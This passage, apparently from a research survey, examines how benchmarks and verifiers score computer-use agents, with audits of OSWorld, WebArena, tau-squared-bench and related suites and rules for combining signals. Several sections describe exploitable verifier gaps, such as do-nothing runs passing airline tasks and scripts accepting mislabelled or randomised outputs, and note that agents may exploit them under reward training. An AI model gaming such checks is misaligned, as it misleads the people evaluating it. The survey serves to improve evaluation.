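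Many of the agents' failures come from selecting a change without applying it. Guan and colleagues used a set of rules to classify 8,864 failed runs by five models, and assigned 11.6% to a missing commit or confirmation. In another 19.9%, the agent lost a temporary state, such as an open menu or a text selection, before it could commit the change. When a language model classified 2,752 failures by a single model, the shares were 20.0% and 15.0%, respectively.

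These figures describe agents' mistakes, not verifiers'. A verifier that checked only the selected values might pass some of the runs with a missing commit, but the study does not count how many of those runs ended with the right values displayed. The suite also has 30 tasks for each component type, however rare that type is in practice, so the shares may differ in ordinary work.

Testers can run similar checks on desktop programs if they can modify them. *ScienceBoard* (2025) adds a small server to each scientific application. The server starts with the application and answers queries about the application's current internal state. *LabOSBench* (2026) simulates laboratory instruments as web pages that log their state at every step, so the verifier can still find a setting even if the agent later changed it.

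Like the accessibility tree, live checks reveal little about appearance, and they cannot settle whether an outside server stored a form.

### When the screen confirms something that nobody stored

It may seem sensible to give one signal priority, for example by trusting the database whenever it disagrees with the screen. The following cases show why that fails:

| Application | On screen | In the readable database | Correct verdict |
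|---|---|---|---|
| Expense system on the tester's server | Thank-you page | No new claim | Fail |
| Static mock form | Thank-you page | No new record | Pass |
| Expense system whose page crashed after the write | Error message | One new claim | Pass |
| Outside portal | Thank-you page | No new record | Unsettled |

No fixed order of priority between the database and the screen gives the right verdict for every row, because the first two rows have the same readings and opposite verdicts. If the verifier always follows the database when the two disagree, it rejects every correct run on the mock form. If it always follows the screen, it accepts every false confirmation from the expense system and rejects the run in the third row.

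The verifier has to account for what a successful run leaves behind in that application. A missing record is strong evidence of failure if every successful run creates one, but it isn't evidence if successful runs never do. A tester can find this out by completing the task by hand and noting which signals change.

Kong and colleagues do something close to this. After designing a task, they have a person complete it in the test environment and require the verifier to award full marks. If the person can't get full marks within five attempts, the task goes back for revision. This would catch a database check on a form that never writes to the database, but not a verifier that accepts false confirmations, because the person's successful run would pass whether or not the verifier had this flaw.

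*EgoUseBench* tests whether its verifier rejects incorrect final states. It takes accepted final states and removes required content, changes a quantity or adds something unrelated. The verifier must reject the result unless it matches another valid answer. To cover false confirmations, a tester would also have to make the server discard a submission while the page still displays its thank-you message.

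The tester cannot do that for an outside portal, but can submit some valid claims by hand and later ask the company whether they arrived. If 30 out of 30 arrived, the portal's confirmations are probably reliable, though a false confirmation rate of up to about 10% is still compatible with that result at 95% confidence. The test is also weak evidence about claims with unusual mistakes, which an agent may be more likely to submit than a careful tester.

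## How often do existing benchmarks give the wrong verdict?

Auditors have looked for wrong verdicts in two ways. Some re-examine runs that a benchmark has already scored, and mostly report successes that the benchmark rejected. Others build runs whose correct verdict they know in advance, and mostly find failures that the verifier accepts.

### 150 runs scored as failures

Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 public recordings that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Of these, 57 came from OSWorld-Verified. The other 93 came from a collection of web runs that Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had published with *AGENTREWARDBENCH*. They covered WebArena, WorkArena, VisualWebArena (which adds tasks that depend on images) and AssistantBench (whose questions require searching the live web). Each run received one of four labels:

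- **Genuine failure:** the agent did not complete the task.
- **False negative:** the agent completed the task, but the verifier rejected the run.
- **Broken task:** the task was impossible, its reference was out of date, or the environment blocked the agent.
- **Unclear:** the recording does not settle the matter.

Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently labelled every run using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure, and 30 on which they agreed. When the two groups agreed, their label was final. A majority vote decided the rest. The 46 runs that no person reviewed kept the label the models had agreed on.

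Twenty-three of the 150 verdicts were wrong, or 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Sixteen were false negatives (10.7%) and seven came from broken tasks (4.7%). Another five runs were unclear.

| Benchmark | What its verifier reads | Runs | False negatives | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
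| WebArena | Answer, page address and page content | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Answer, page address, page content and images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in ServiceNow | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | Answer | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

In all five WebArena errors, text matching rejected a correct answer. One task asked the agent to find which of the top ten posts in a book forum recommended a single book. The agent listed all five such posts correctly, and WebArena failed it. In OSWorld's eight false negatives, the agent reached the goal in a way the scripts did not allow for. AssistantBench's errors came from the live web. One agent searching for a restaurant got an error from DuckDuckGo, then a CAPTCHA from Google.

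WorkArena probably did well because its verifier compares particular fields of a stored record, which leaves little room for differences in wording. But with only 24 runs, the true error rate could be as high as about 12% at 95% confidence. On WorkArena++, a harder successor, Lù and colleagues' experts counted 18.4% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs as successes, while the benchmark's own checks counted 8.1%. A review of failures also cannot detect wrongly accepted runs, such as those WorkArena passed even though Abrich had planted an unrequested change.

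The labels are uncertain. On the 104 runs that everyone judged, the share of verdicts that judges called wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one human group. Those runs were harder than average because they included every disagreement between the models. The judges also worked from recordings, while OSWorld's scripts check the machine's state, so a correct rejection of an unsaved edit could look to the judges like a false negative.

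Dong and colleagues also had the models repeat the work without screenshots. GPT-5.5 then reported 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude reported 6 instead of 10. Without images, a judge can read that the agent clicked "Save" but may not see what happened next. Some of the drop may be ordinary variation between runs, and the models' labels were not confirmed as errors. Still, the result suggests that an auditor with only a text log will miss many of the successes that a benchmark wrongly rejected.

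### Why the error rate cannot correct a leaderboard

Suppose a benchmark reports a 60% success rate, and 10.7% of its recorded failures are false negatives. Moving those runs to the successes gives:

corrected rate = 0.60 + (1 − 0.60) × 0.107 = 0.643

The corrected rate is about 64.3%. It would be 65.5% if the benchmark's designers also dropped the 4.7% of failures that came from broken tasks.

The audit does not justify applying this correction to a published leaderboard, because the formula leaves out false positives, which Dong and colleagues did not look for. If about 7% of the benchmark's passes were wrong, removing them would cancel the whole gain.

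The 10.7% is also an average over a mix of benchmarks that the auditors chose. They sampled a fixed number of runs from each benchmark, spread across agents and, for OSWorld, types of application. Using WebArena's error rate instead would give a corrected score of 68.7%, while using WorkArena's would leave it at 60%. Even WebArena's rate is very imprecise, because five errors in 23 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 42%.

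The share of recorded failures that are false negatives depends on how good the agent is. Take a verifier that rejects 10% of successes and accepts no failures. An agent that truly succeeds in 30 of 100 runs will have 3 false negatives among 73 recorded failures, or 4%. An agent that succeeds in 90 will have 9 among 19, or 47%. A share measured on older, weaker agents may therefore be far too low for the agents now at the top of a leaderboard.

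### OSWorld after its repair

*Agentic Reward Modeling*, the paper on a verifier that tries the least intrusive checks first, includes an audit of OSWorld-Verified. Two agents each attempted the 361 tasks that don't involve Google Drive. The benchmark's scripts passed 55.9% of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.4% of those by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much smaller model, for a total of roughly 280 passes and 440 failures.

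People reviewed every pass and found no false positives. Two annotators, both GUI agent researchers, then reviewed the failures. One found 37 false negatives and the other found 35, with 34 in common. When the annotators disagreed, the script's verdict stood.

The counts appear to refer to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had about 159 recorded failures. If so, about 21% of its failures were false negatives, and counting the 34 agreed cases as successes would raise its success rate from 55.9% to about 65%. The 21% share is higher than the 14% in Dong and colleagues' OSWorld sample, but the two audits used different agents and reviewers.

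The paper gives three causes, with an example of each:

- **An unexpected method.** The task was to change the Chrome browser's language to Korean. The agent did this with shell commands instead of the settings page, and the script failed the run.
- **An incomplete list of correct answers.** The agent had to identify a photo of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only names such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".
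- **An ambiguous instruction.** The agent had to add a column to a table that already had columns A and B. It used column D, and the script checked only column C.

These errors remained after a repair that took about ten people roughly two months. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that the designers had already spent more than 400 hours checking the original tasks before their release. Where possible, the repair team changed the scripts rather than the instructions, to keep new scores comparable with old ones. In one task, the agent had to double the line spacing of the first two paragraphs. The blank line between them could reasonably keep its old spacing or change with the rest, so a script that accepts only one result fails some correct runs.

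The absence of false positives is good evidence about these two agents, but the scripts could still accept mistakes that these agents did not make. For example, the flaw that Epoch AI found in the zoom script produces a false positive only when an agent zooms out too far. The reviewers may also have missed failures that left no trace in the recordings.

Errors in a benchmark's verdicts also distort tests of other verifiers. The verifier in *Agentic Reward Modeling* agreed with OSWorld's scripts on 83.1% of Claude's runs but with the human-corrected verdicts on 92.9%, so much of its apparent error came from the scripts. The same problem affects any study that treats a benchmark's own checks as correct, including Sun and colleagues' comparison of screenshots and accessibility trees.

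### WebArena's missing successes

Lù and colleagues had six experts label 1,302 runs by four models. The experts could open the environment and the accessibility tree when the screenshots were not enough. The benchmarks' checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts called successful. Of the runs the checks passed, the experts called 83.8% successful.

The two sets of verdicts give very different success rates on WebArena:

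| Agent | Experts | WebArena's checks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

These models are old, but the table shows how an unreliable verifier can change a ranking. According to the experts, Claude led Qwen by almost 22 points. WebArena's checks showed a lead of only 1.3 points and put Qwen ahead of GPT-4o.

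One cause was strict text matching. A user asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine, and an agent replied that the closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park. WebArena marked this answer wrong because it required an exact match with "Acadia National Park". An agent that answers in full sentences loses more points under this rule than one that gives only the name, which may explain why the checks affected the four agents so unevenly.

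The published percentages imply about 55 false negatives among 229 recorded failures on WebArena (24%) and about 17 false positives among 81 passes (21%), so WebArena made errors in both directions. The false negative rate is close to the 22% that Dong and colleagues found in a small sample from the same collection.

*Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a computer-use agent, describes two ways text matching can give the wrong verdict in WebArena. In 176 tasks, the check only requires certain words to appear somewhere in the answer, so a wrong answer that contains them can pass. Another 45 tasks require an exact match, so a correct answer can fail because of a harmless variation. A manual review for the paper also corrected wrong labels on 71 tasks. The agent's developers were reporting their own score on the benchmark, so they had an interest in finding successes that it had rejected.

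Some other false positives occurred because the original WebArena checked only the open page. ServiceNow describes a task in which the user wants a piece of data, and an agent could pass by opening the right page without retrieving the data. ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*, a guide to the revised task format, adds that an agent could also pass by running out of steps while the right page was open. WebArena-Verified can catch such runs by checking the operation and outcome that the agent reports.

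The repair described in *WebArena Verified* covered all 812 tasks. It corrected reference answers, clarified instructions, and replaced loose word searches with comparisons that recognise different ways of writing dates, prices and other common values. The paper reports that this reduced false negatives by about 11% for one baseline agent. If that is a relative reduction, nearly nine in ten of the agent's false negatives remained. Chow and colleagues found that the new checks can also reject a correct post if the expected browser request is missing.

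Clearer answer formats can also expose mistakes that ambiguous ones hide. One task asks for the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls. Agents interpreted "full address" differently, so the new version specifies the name, state and postcode. One agent on the leaderboard gave a long address for the airport in Buffalo and said it was the only one. The corrected reference lists two airports, so that answer was wrong regardless of format.

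### Human review of WebArena-Lite

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.5, on 165 tasks selected from WebArena. They ran it in four settings, each with a tool that kept notes on the agent's progress. In two, the agent also had a written guide to useful routes and steps. The original WebArena checks scored every run, and then people reviewed the failures.

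| Setting | Step limit | Original successes | After review | Successes recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Notes | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 9 |
| Notes and guide | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 12 |
| Notes | 25 | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 14 |
| Notes and guide | 25 | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 12 |

The review found that 47 of the 468 recorded failures, or 10%, were successes. Correcting them raised the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the setting. The wrong verdicts usually came from strict answer formats, changes that the final check missed, and correct results followed by an invalid last action.

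The review also changed a conclusion about the agent. Before the review, raising the limit from 15 to 25 steps without the guide seemed to reduce successes from 49 to 43. After the review, successes fell only from 58 to 57, so nearly all of the apparent decline came from the verifier. Each setting had only one attempt per task, so chance could also explain small differences.

Gan and colleagues gave priority to the environment's stored state, then to screenshots and the results of individual actions. They did not let the agent's own notes override this evidence. In one task, the agent entered the correct dates for a February sales report and claimed substantial progress in its notes, but it stopped before running the report, so the run remained a failure.

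The reviewers looked only at failures, so they could only raise the score. Most decisions rested on one reviewer's judgement, though ambiguous cases got a second review. The corrected rates are probably closer to the truth than the originals, but they may be slightly too high if some of WebArena's passes were also wrong.

### Runs that should have failed

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) looked for wrongly accepted runs by testing benchmarks' official verifiers on runs built for the study. One of the benchmarks was τ²-bench (tau-squared-bench), in which an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a bank and changes records through software commands. Its agents do not use a GUI, but its verifier compares databases, as many GUI benchmarks do.

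For each of 146 tasks, the team started from the benchmark's reference solution and made several versions:

- The reference itself should pass.
- A run that does nothing should fail.
- A near-miss, which leaves out a step or changes one value slightly, should fail.
- An equivalent run, which adds something harmless such as an extra lookup, should pass.

The verifier judged every version correctly on 89 tasks. On another 33, it rejected the run that did nothing but accepted at least one near-miss. On these tasks, it rejected only 53% of the near-misses on average. It never rejected an equivalent run.

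The remaining 24 tasks all involved the airline. Their reference solutions do not change the database, as might happen when a policy forbids what the customer wants, so a run that does nothing passes the database comparison. One of the 24 tasks also requires certain information in the agent's messages. The other 23 have no further check, so an agent that never acted would get full marks on them and score 23 out of 146 on this set, or 16%.

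Zhang and colleagues found defects in five other benchmarks. The table leaves out tasks they could not test because the reference solution failed or the environment did not run properly.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed defects |
|---|---:|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong result or reject a correct one |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to a correct code change with one part removed |
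| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input, and 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 accept a defective output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 3 accept a defective output |

Agents' Last Exam is the closest of these benchmarks to ordinary computer use, because its agents work in real programs through both a GUI and a terminal. A model read its scoring scripts and reported 723 possible defects, and a second model tried to refute them. Of the 158 it did not refute, 91 would make a script too lenient and 29 would make it too strict.

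The team then tested 70 of the possible defects by running counterexamples. They confirmed 36 and refuted two. Most of the other tests were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks. The table includes only the 27 tasks with at least one confirmed defect, so the true number of defective tasks may be higher.

In one of the confirmed cases, the agent had to process customer transactions. The script compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer". In another case, the agent had to write a statistical analysis of survival times. The script searched the code for certain patterns without running it, and passed a version that had replaced the survival times with random numbers.

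These figures count the tasks whose verifiers can accept a particular mistake. They don't measure how often agents make it, so they are compatible with the OSWorld-Verified audit, in which people found no false positives among two agents' passes. Agents may make such mistakes more often if developers use the verdicts as training rewards.

### Which errors another signal could fix

Another signal helps only if the verifier lacked a fact it needed. Some of the wrong verdicts reported in the audits were of this kind, but many others came from how the verifier used its evidence or from the task itself.

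| Cause | Example | What would fix the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | An airline task passes a run that does nothing | A check of the conversation |
| Evidence from one place only | Chrome's language changed through the shell | Possibly a check of the language that Chrome displays |
| Incomplete check | Transactions assigned to an unknown customer | A check of each row in the same output |
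| Strict text matching | A full sentence naming Acadia National Park | A better comparison of the same answer |
| Ambiguous instruction | A new column in D instead of C | A clearer instruction, or a script that accepts both |
| Broken environment | A battery reading on a machine with no battery data | A working environment, or removal of the task |

The airline tasks are the clearest case for a second signal. The database is the same whether the agent correctly explained the airline's policy or said nothing, so a grader has to check the conversation to tell the two apart. WebArena's page checks had a similar gap, because the page address does not show whether the agent answered the question.

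Of the 23 wrong verdicts that Dong and colleagues found, at least 12 could not have been corrected by adding another state signal. Five were WebArena answers that the verifier had received but compared too strictly, and seven were broken tasks. The remaining 11 were eight OSWorld runs and three VisualWebArena runs, so another signal could have corrected at most 7% of the 150 verdicts. The actual number is probably lower, because a script can fail to accept a result that it is able to read, as happened with the name "Mount Huashan.jpg" in the OSWorld-Verified audit.

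Replacing strict text matching with a model judge can introduce errors. MCP-Atlas, which tests agents that call software tools, has a model compare each answer with a list of facts. The judge's instructions allow numbers to differ by up to 5%. When Zhang and colleagues tested this tolerance, the judge rejected values that were 4% off on 100 of the 500 tasks and accepted values that were 6% off on 40. A short program would check numbers more reliably.

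When an instruction is ambiguous, someone has to decide what counts as success. XLANG Lab gives the example of a user who asks an agent to switch off Bluetooth on a computer where Bluetooth is already unavailable. Checking the Bluetooth settings would confirm that it is unavailable, but would not determine whether the agent should report success or say the task is impossible.

When the environment is broken, more evidence may only confirm that the agent failed. In one OSWorld task, the agent must get the battery percentage on a virtual machine whose power-supply folder is empty. A screenshot, a log and a file check would all correctly show that the agent did not complete the task. To avoid blaming the agent, the tester has to find out whether the task can be completed at all, for example by trying it by hand before the test.

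## How should conflicting signals be combined into one verdict?

A verifier that reads several signals needs a rule for runs where they conflict. The table below lists the readings for the five end states of the expense claim, assuming that the false confirmation comes with a success code, that the browser sends the outside claim straight to the portal, and that the portal's thank-you page looks like the company's.

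| End state | Screen | Accessibility tree | Network trace | Company database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Stored once | Thank-you page | Thank-you text, company links | One request to the company | One new claim |
| B. False confirmation | Thank-you page | Thank-you text, company links | One request to the company | No new claim |
| C. Not submitted | Filled form | Filled form | No request | No new claim |
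| D. Stored twice | Thank-you page | Thank-you text, company links | Two requests to the company | Two new claims |
| E. Sent to outside portal | Thank-you page | Thank-you text, portal links | One request to the portal | No new claim |
| **Pairs that look the same** | AB, AD, AE, BD, BE, DE | AB, AD, BD | AB | BC, BE, CE |

No single signal separates all five states, but the network trace and the database together do. Only A and B look the same in the trace, and the database differs between them. For this task, the screen and the tree add nothing to what the trace and the database show. None of the four signals shows whether a run that ended in E succeeded.

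### Four ways to combine signals

The strictest rule requires every signal to support success. It correctly rejects the false confirmation and the duplicate, because the database contradicts the thank-you page. But it also rejects every claim sent to the portal, including those the portal stored.

The most lenient rule accepts a run if any signal supports success. Under this rule, a thank-you page is enough, so the false confirmation and the duplicate both pass.

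A verifier can also rank the signals and follow the highest-ranked one available. Ranking the database first gives the right verdict for A to D, but it marks successful portal claims as failures, as it does with correct submissions of a mock form.

The remaining option is to check each requirement with a signal that can show whether it was met. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026), a paper on judging GUI tasks, describes a verifier that works this way. It uses system tools for files and settings, application tools for documents and spreadsheets, and GUI tools for anything it can reach only through the interface. If a user asks for a centred title in a saved presentation, a verifier can check the file system to confirm that the presentation exists and a rendered slide to confirm that the title is centred.

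Matching each requirement to a signal avoids many conflicts, because the screen no longer counts as evidence of what the server stored. But choosing the right signal requires knowing the application. If the verifier uses the wrong signal for a requirement and checks no other, nothing will reveal the mistake.

### The arithmetic of "all" and "any"

Doctors face a similar choice when they combine two diagnostic tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes an AND rule, which requires both tests to be positive, and an OR rule, which requires only one.

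To apply these rules to verifiers, suppose a screenshot judge accepts 90% of successes and 15% of failures, and a check of the accessibility tree accepts 95% of successes and 10% of failures. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that among successes, and separately among failures, one verdict gives no information about the other. Then:

all: successes accepted = 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, failures accepted = 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015

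any: successes accepted = 1 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.995, failures accepted = 1 − 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.235

For 2,000 runs, of which 1,200 succeeded, this gives:

| Rule | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Wrong verdicts | Measured success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Screenshot judge alone | 120 | 120 | 240 | 60.0% |
| Tree check alone | 60 | 80 | 140 | 61.0% |
| All | 174 | 12 | 186 | 51.9% |
| Any | 6 | 188 | 194 | 69.1% |

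Both combinations make more mistakes than the tree check alone, and a different mix of them. Compared with the tree check, "all" accepts 68 fewer failures but rejects 114 more successes. That may be acceptable when choosing runs to train the next agent, since there are usually more runs to choose from. It is a poor fit for a leaderboard, because the two rules would give the same agent scores 17 points apart.

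Each additional required signal causes more successful runs to be rejected. If their errors were independent, four signals that each accept 95% of successful runs would together accept only 81%. Some of these rejections penalise the agent for taking an unusual route. For example, WebArena-Verified fails a correct forum post when the expected browser request is missing.

Frequent checks during a run have the same problem. Abrich calculates that a judge with a 5% chance of wrongly objecting at each step would object at least once in 72% of correct 25-step runs. Checking only three commits would reduce that to 14%. In Abrich's test on desktop recordings, a small visual judge that checked every step rejected all 63 successful runs. Checking only around commits misses few errors in stored data, but it can miss a wrong answer to a question, because answering involves no commit.

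### Shared blind spots

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that analysts often assume that tests are independent because this simplifies the mathematics and because test manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on each other. That assumption is hard to defend for verifiers that read the same interface.

A false thank-you page could mislead both the screenshot judge and the tree check. Suppose that both accept the same 64 of the 800 failures, or 8%. The usual correction, given for example in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, is to add a covariance term, which measures how far the errors occur together:

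failures accepted by both = 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.065 = 0.08

The "all" rule now accepts 64 failures instead of 12. If all 80 failures that the tree check accepts were among the 120 that the screenshot judge accepts, adding the judge to the tree check would remove no false positives and could still reject more successes. The 64 shared errors have the opposite effect on the "any" rule, which now accepts 136 failures instead of 188.

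A database query would be a better check to pair with the screenshot judge, because a page that shows false information does not affect the query. The two could still share other errors. If both look for a claim of $420 because of the same misreading of the instruction, their agreement is little evidence that the verdict is correct.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this problem among language models. Nine models from seven developers answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. From the average correlation between the models' errors, Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

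effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been 99.99%. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

Kohli used language questions and deliberately included many on which people disagree, so the figure of 2.2 does not transfer to computer-use agents. The cause probably still applies, because several models that judge the same final screenshot all lack the same facts. Another signal should therefore usually help more than another judge. When Sun and colleagues ran their verifier repeatedly, they similarly found that adding a pass with visual evidence helped more than repeating a pass with the same kind of evidence.

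### VeriCUA's procedure

VeriCUA, Sun and colleagues' verifier, matches signals to requirements and also has rules about how much evidence each verdict needs. With access to the machine, it works as follows:

1. **Inspect the application.** VeriCUA lists the relevant folders, databases and table structures. On Android, it also has a record of the application's storage from before the run.
2. **Write the requirements.** A model turns the instruction into separate conditions on the end state. Hard requirements are necessary for success, and soft ones are additional checks. A folder that VeriCUA found is only a place to look, so it does not become a requirement.
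3. **Choose the checks.** For each hard requirement, VeriCUA aims to write two checks that look in different places. A check consists of one or more readings, through code or the GUI, and a test of what they returned.
4. **Label the evidence.** Each reading is either attested, meaning an observation of the state, or asserted, meaning a claim or a sign of intent. The agent's "task complete" message is asserted. Readings from the machine also carry the label persistent or volatile. The software that runs the checks assigns these labels, so the model cannot promote a claim to an observation. It also rejects any finding that cites a reading that never took place.
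5. **Reach a verdict.** One attested, persistent confirmation is enough to mark a requirement as met. Marking it as unmet takes two refutations from separate checks. The run passes if all hard requirements are met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise, VeriCUA abstains.

For the expense claim, the hard requirement would be exactly one new $240 claim for the employee. If the server stored the claim once, a database query is enough to confirm the requirement. If the agent never submitted the form, the query returns no new claim, and the employee's list of claims can serve as the second signal that refutes the requirement. The thank-you page is volatile, so it cannot confirm the requirement.

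Two refutations can also be wrong for the same reason. When there is only one sensible place to look, VeriCUA's instructions allow two separate checks of that place. If the claim went to the outside portal, two searches of the company's database would both find nothing, and VeriCUA could mark a successful run as failed. The initial inspection should reduce this risk, but only if it shows that the application sends claims elsewhere.

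One reading can confirm a requirement, but a run succeeds only if it meets every requirement. If VeriCUA confirms each requirement in 95% of successful runs and its misses are independent, it will confirm all five requirements of a task in only 77% of those runs. Sun and colleagues found that VeriCUA recognised a smaller share of successful runs on AndroidWorld as the number of hard requirements grew.

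VeriCUA applies a stricter rule for confirmation when it has only a recording. It examines the recording along up to three separate paths, searching forwards for support and backwards for contradictions. It counts a requirement as met only if every completed path yields attested support. It treats a screenshot taken before a click as only a claim about the click's result, even if the pointer is over the right button.

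### What the extra checks cost

VeriCUA agrees with benchmark labels more often than the simpler verifiers in Sun and colleagues' comparison, but it takes a lot of computation and time. In their first set of Android runs, it used about 39,000 tokens (the units of text and image data a model processes) and 97 seconds per run. A checking script that a model wrote for each task used 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds.

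On WebArena, VeriCUA used 150,000 to 208,000 tokens per run, while three simpler judges together used 43,000 to 61,000. The difference was larger on OSReward, a collection of recordings with human labels, where VeriCUA used 345,000 to 378,000 tokens, about ten times as many as the three judges combined. Sun and colleagues recommend VeriCUA for filtering data and assigning rewards, not for interactive use.

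One way to save money is to collect more evidence only when the first signal is unclear. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a medical version, in which only patients with an indeterminate first result take a second test. The staged checks in *Agentic Reward Modeling* apply the same idea to computer-use agents.

Checking signals in stages can fail when the first stage returns a wrong verdict with high confidence. If the verifier treats a false thank-you page as clear evidence, it never runs the database query that would expose the error. A tester can guard against this by requiring the query whenever a task involves committing a change, and letting the verifier stop early on tasks about what is visible on the screen.

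*Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards* (Zhizhou Wang, Yaxi Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a verifier to decide what to check and when to stop. The system is also called VeriCUA but is separate from Sun and colleagues' system. In one example, the agent had to add notes to every slide in a presentation. GPT-5.4, working from instructions alone, requested a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict. The trained verifier looked for a slide without notes and stopped when it found one, because a single missing note was enough to fail the run.

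During training, skipping inspection of the machine increases both the verifier's reward for a correct verdict and its penalty for a wrong one. On average across three benchmarks, the trained verifier agreed with the official checks on 74.1% of runs, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.4 with worked examples. It also used 48% to 60% fewer tokens for inspection, not counting those used by the model that reaches the verdict.

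Runs that the verifier leaves unresolved get the lowest reward. This discourages endless checking, but a wrong guess then earns a higher reward than abstaining. Such a verifier may be useful for training agents, where a developer needs a reward for every run. For a published score, abstaining would often be better than guessing.

### Ranking evidence and grading checks

The people who reviewed WebArena-Lite runs for Gan and colleagues ranked five signals. They put stored state first, followed by screenshots and the results of the agent's actions, then the agent's final answer, and finally its own notes.

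This order makes sense for tasks that change a website, because an agent's claim that it saved a form should not outweigh the site's own record. It works less well for tasks that ask a question. If a user asks for a driving time, the agent's final answer is the result to be scored, and the map supplies the correct value to compare it with. Ranking the answer fourth makes sense only as a judgement about how reliable it is as evidence of other things. The reviewers also had to record the evidence and the rule behind each correction, which lets others check how they applied the order.

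Abrich's graded read-back, part of a tool that checks an agent's work while it runs, measures how thoroughly the tool checked a change. It has four levels:

| Level | What the tool checks | What it could reveal about the expense claim |
|---|---|---|
| Same screen | The form closed without an error and the saved values or a confirmation number are visible | The form was never submitted |
| Reopened record | The saved record, found again by its identifier | The confirmation was false |
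| Separate session | The record as it appears in another, read-only browser session | The claim existed only in the agent's browser |
| System of record | Row counts and field values in the database, files or programming interface | There is a second claim, or an error in a hidden field |

Higher-level checks aren't always possible or safe, so Abrich's tool uses the same-screen check as its baseline. When a task has several steps, the tool's signed receipt records the weakest level used. If the tool checked the claim in the database but the email to the manager only on the same screen, the receipt is labeled "same screen". A benchmark could use such labels to report how many of its passes were verified against stored records and how many against a confirmation page.

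### NorthCUA's evaluator

The evaluator in *NorthCUA Technical Report* has shell, GUI and browser access to the agent's workspace, so it can choose among many signals. Before it scores the run, it derives criteria from the request, usually three to seven. This order makes it harder for a plausible result to influence what counts as success. The evaluator then reads the recording and, if permitted, inspects the live machine.

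An evaluator with access to the computer can make changes that are later attributed to the agent. If the agent left a document unsaved and the evaluator pressed "Save" during its inspection, a later file check would count the save as the agent's work. NorthCUA therefore stores evidence of the final state before the inspection starts and keeps a separate record of everything the evaluator does.

The evaluator uses read-only checks when possible, and its shell accepts only commands from an approved list. A check that might change something needs explicit permission and a way to preserve the original, such as a copy of the workspace. If neither a copy nor the saved evidence can show whether a requirement was met, the evaluator leaves it unresolved. Sun and colleagues take similar precautions. Their software compares a digital fingerprint of the inspected files and records before and after the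 checks, and it reads the clipboard last because reading it disturbs the screen.

NorthCUA's evaluator can return "success", "partial", "failure" or "uncertain", with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Conflicting evidence, a crashed check or an exhausted inspection budget does not count as proof that the agent failed, but the team does not accept runs with any of these problems as verified demonstrations for training.

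The methods differ most clearly when the screen shows a thank-you page but the database holds no new claim:

| Method | Response to the conflict |
|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite reviewers | Fail the run, because stored state outranks a screenshot |
| VeriCUA with machine access | Fail the run after a second refutation, or abstain without one |
| Abrich's tool | Show the agent the mismatch, allow up to two repairs, then abstain |
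| NorthCUA's evaluator | Investigate further, and return "uncertain" if the conflict remains |

When the record is missing from an expense system on the tester's own server, failing the run is correct, and abstaining ignores good evidence. Caution is more reasonable for an unfamiliar application, because the verifier may only have looked in the wrong database. Abrich's response is useful in a working office but unsuitable for a benchmark of the agent alone, because the feedback helps the agent finish the task.

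### How abstentions affect the score

Abstaining avoids some wrong verdicts, but someone still has to decide how those runs count. Suppose a verifier examines the 200 expense claims, of which 120 succeeded. It abstains on 30 successes and 10 failures and judges the other 160 runs correctly. There are three ways to report the result:

- Counting abstentions as failures gives 90/200, or 45%.
- Excluding them gives 90/160, or about 56%.
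- Reporting both extremes gives a range from 45%, if every abstention was a failure, to 65%, if every one was a success.

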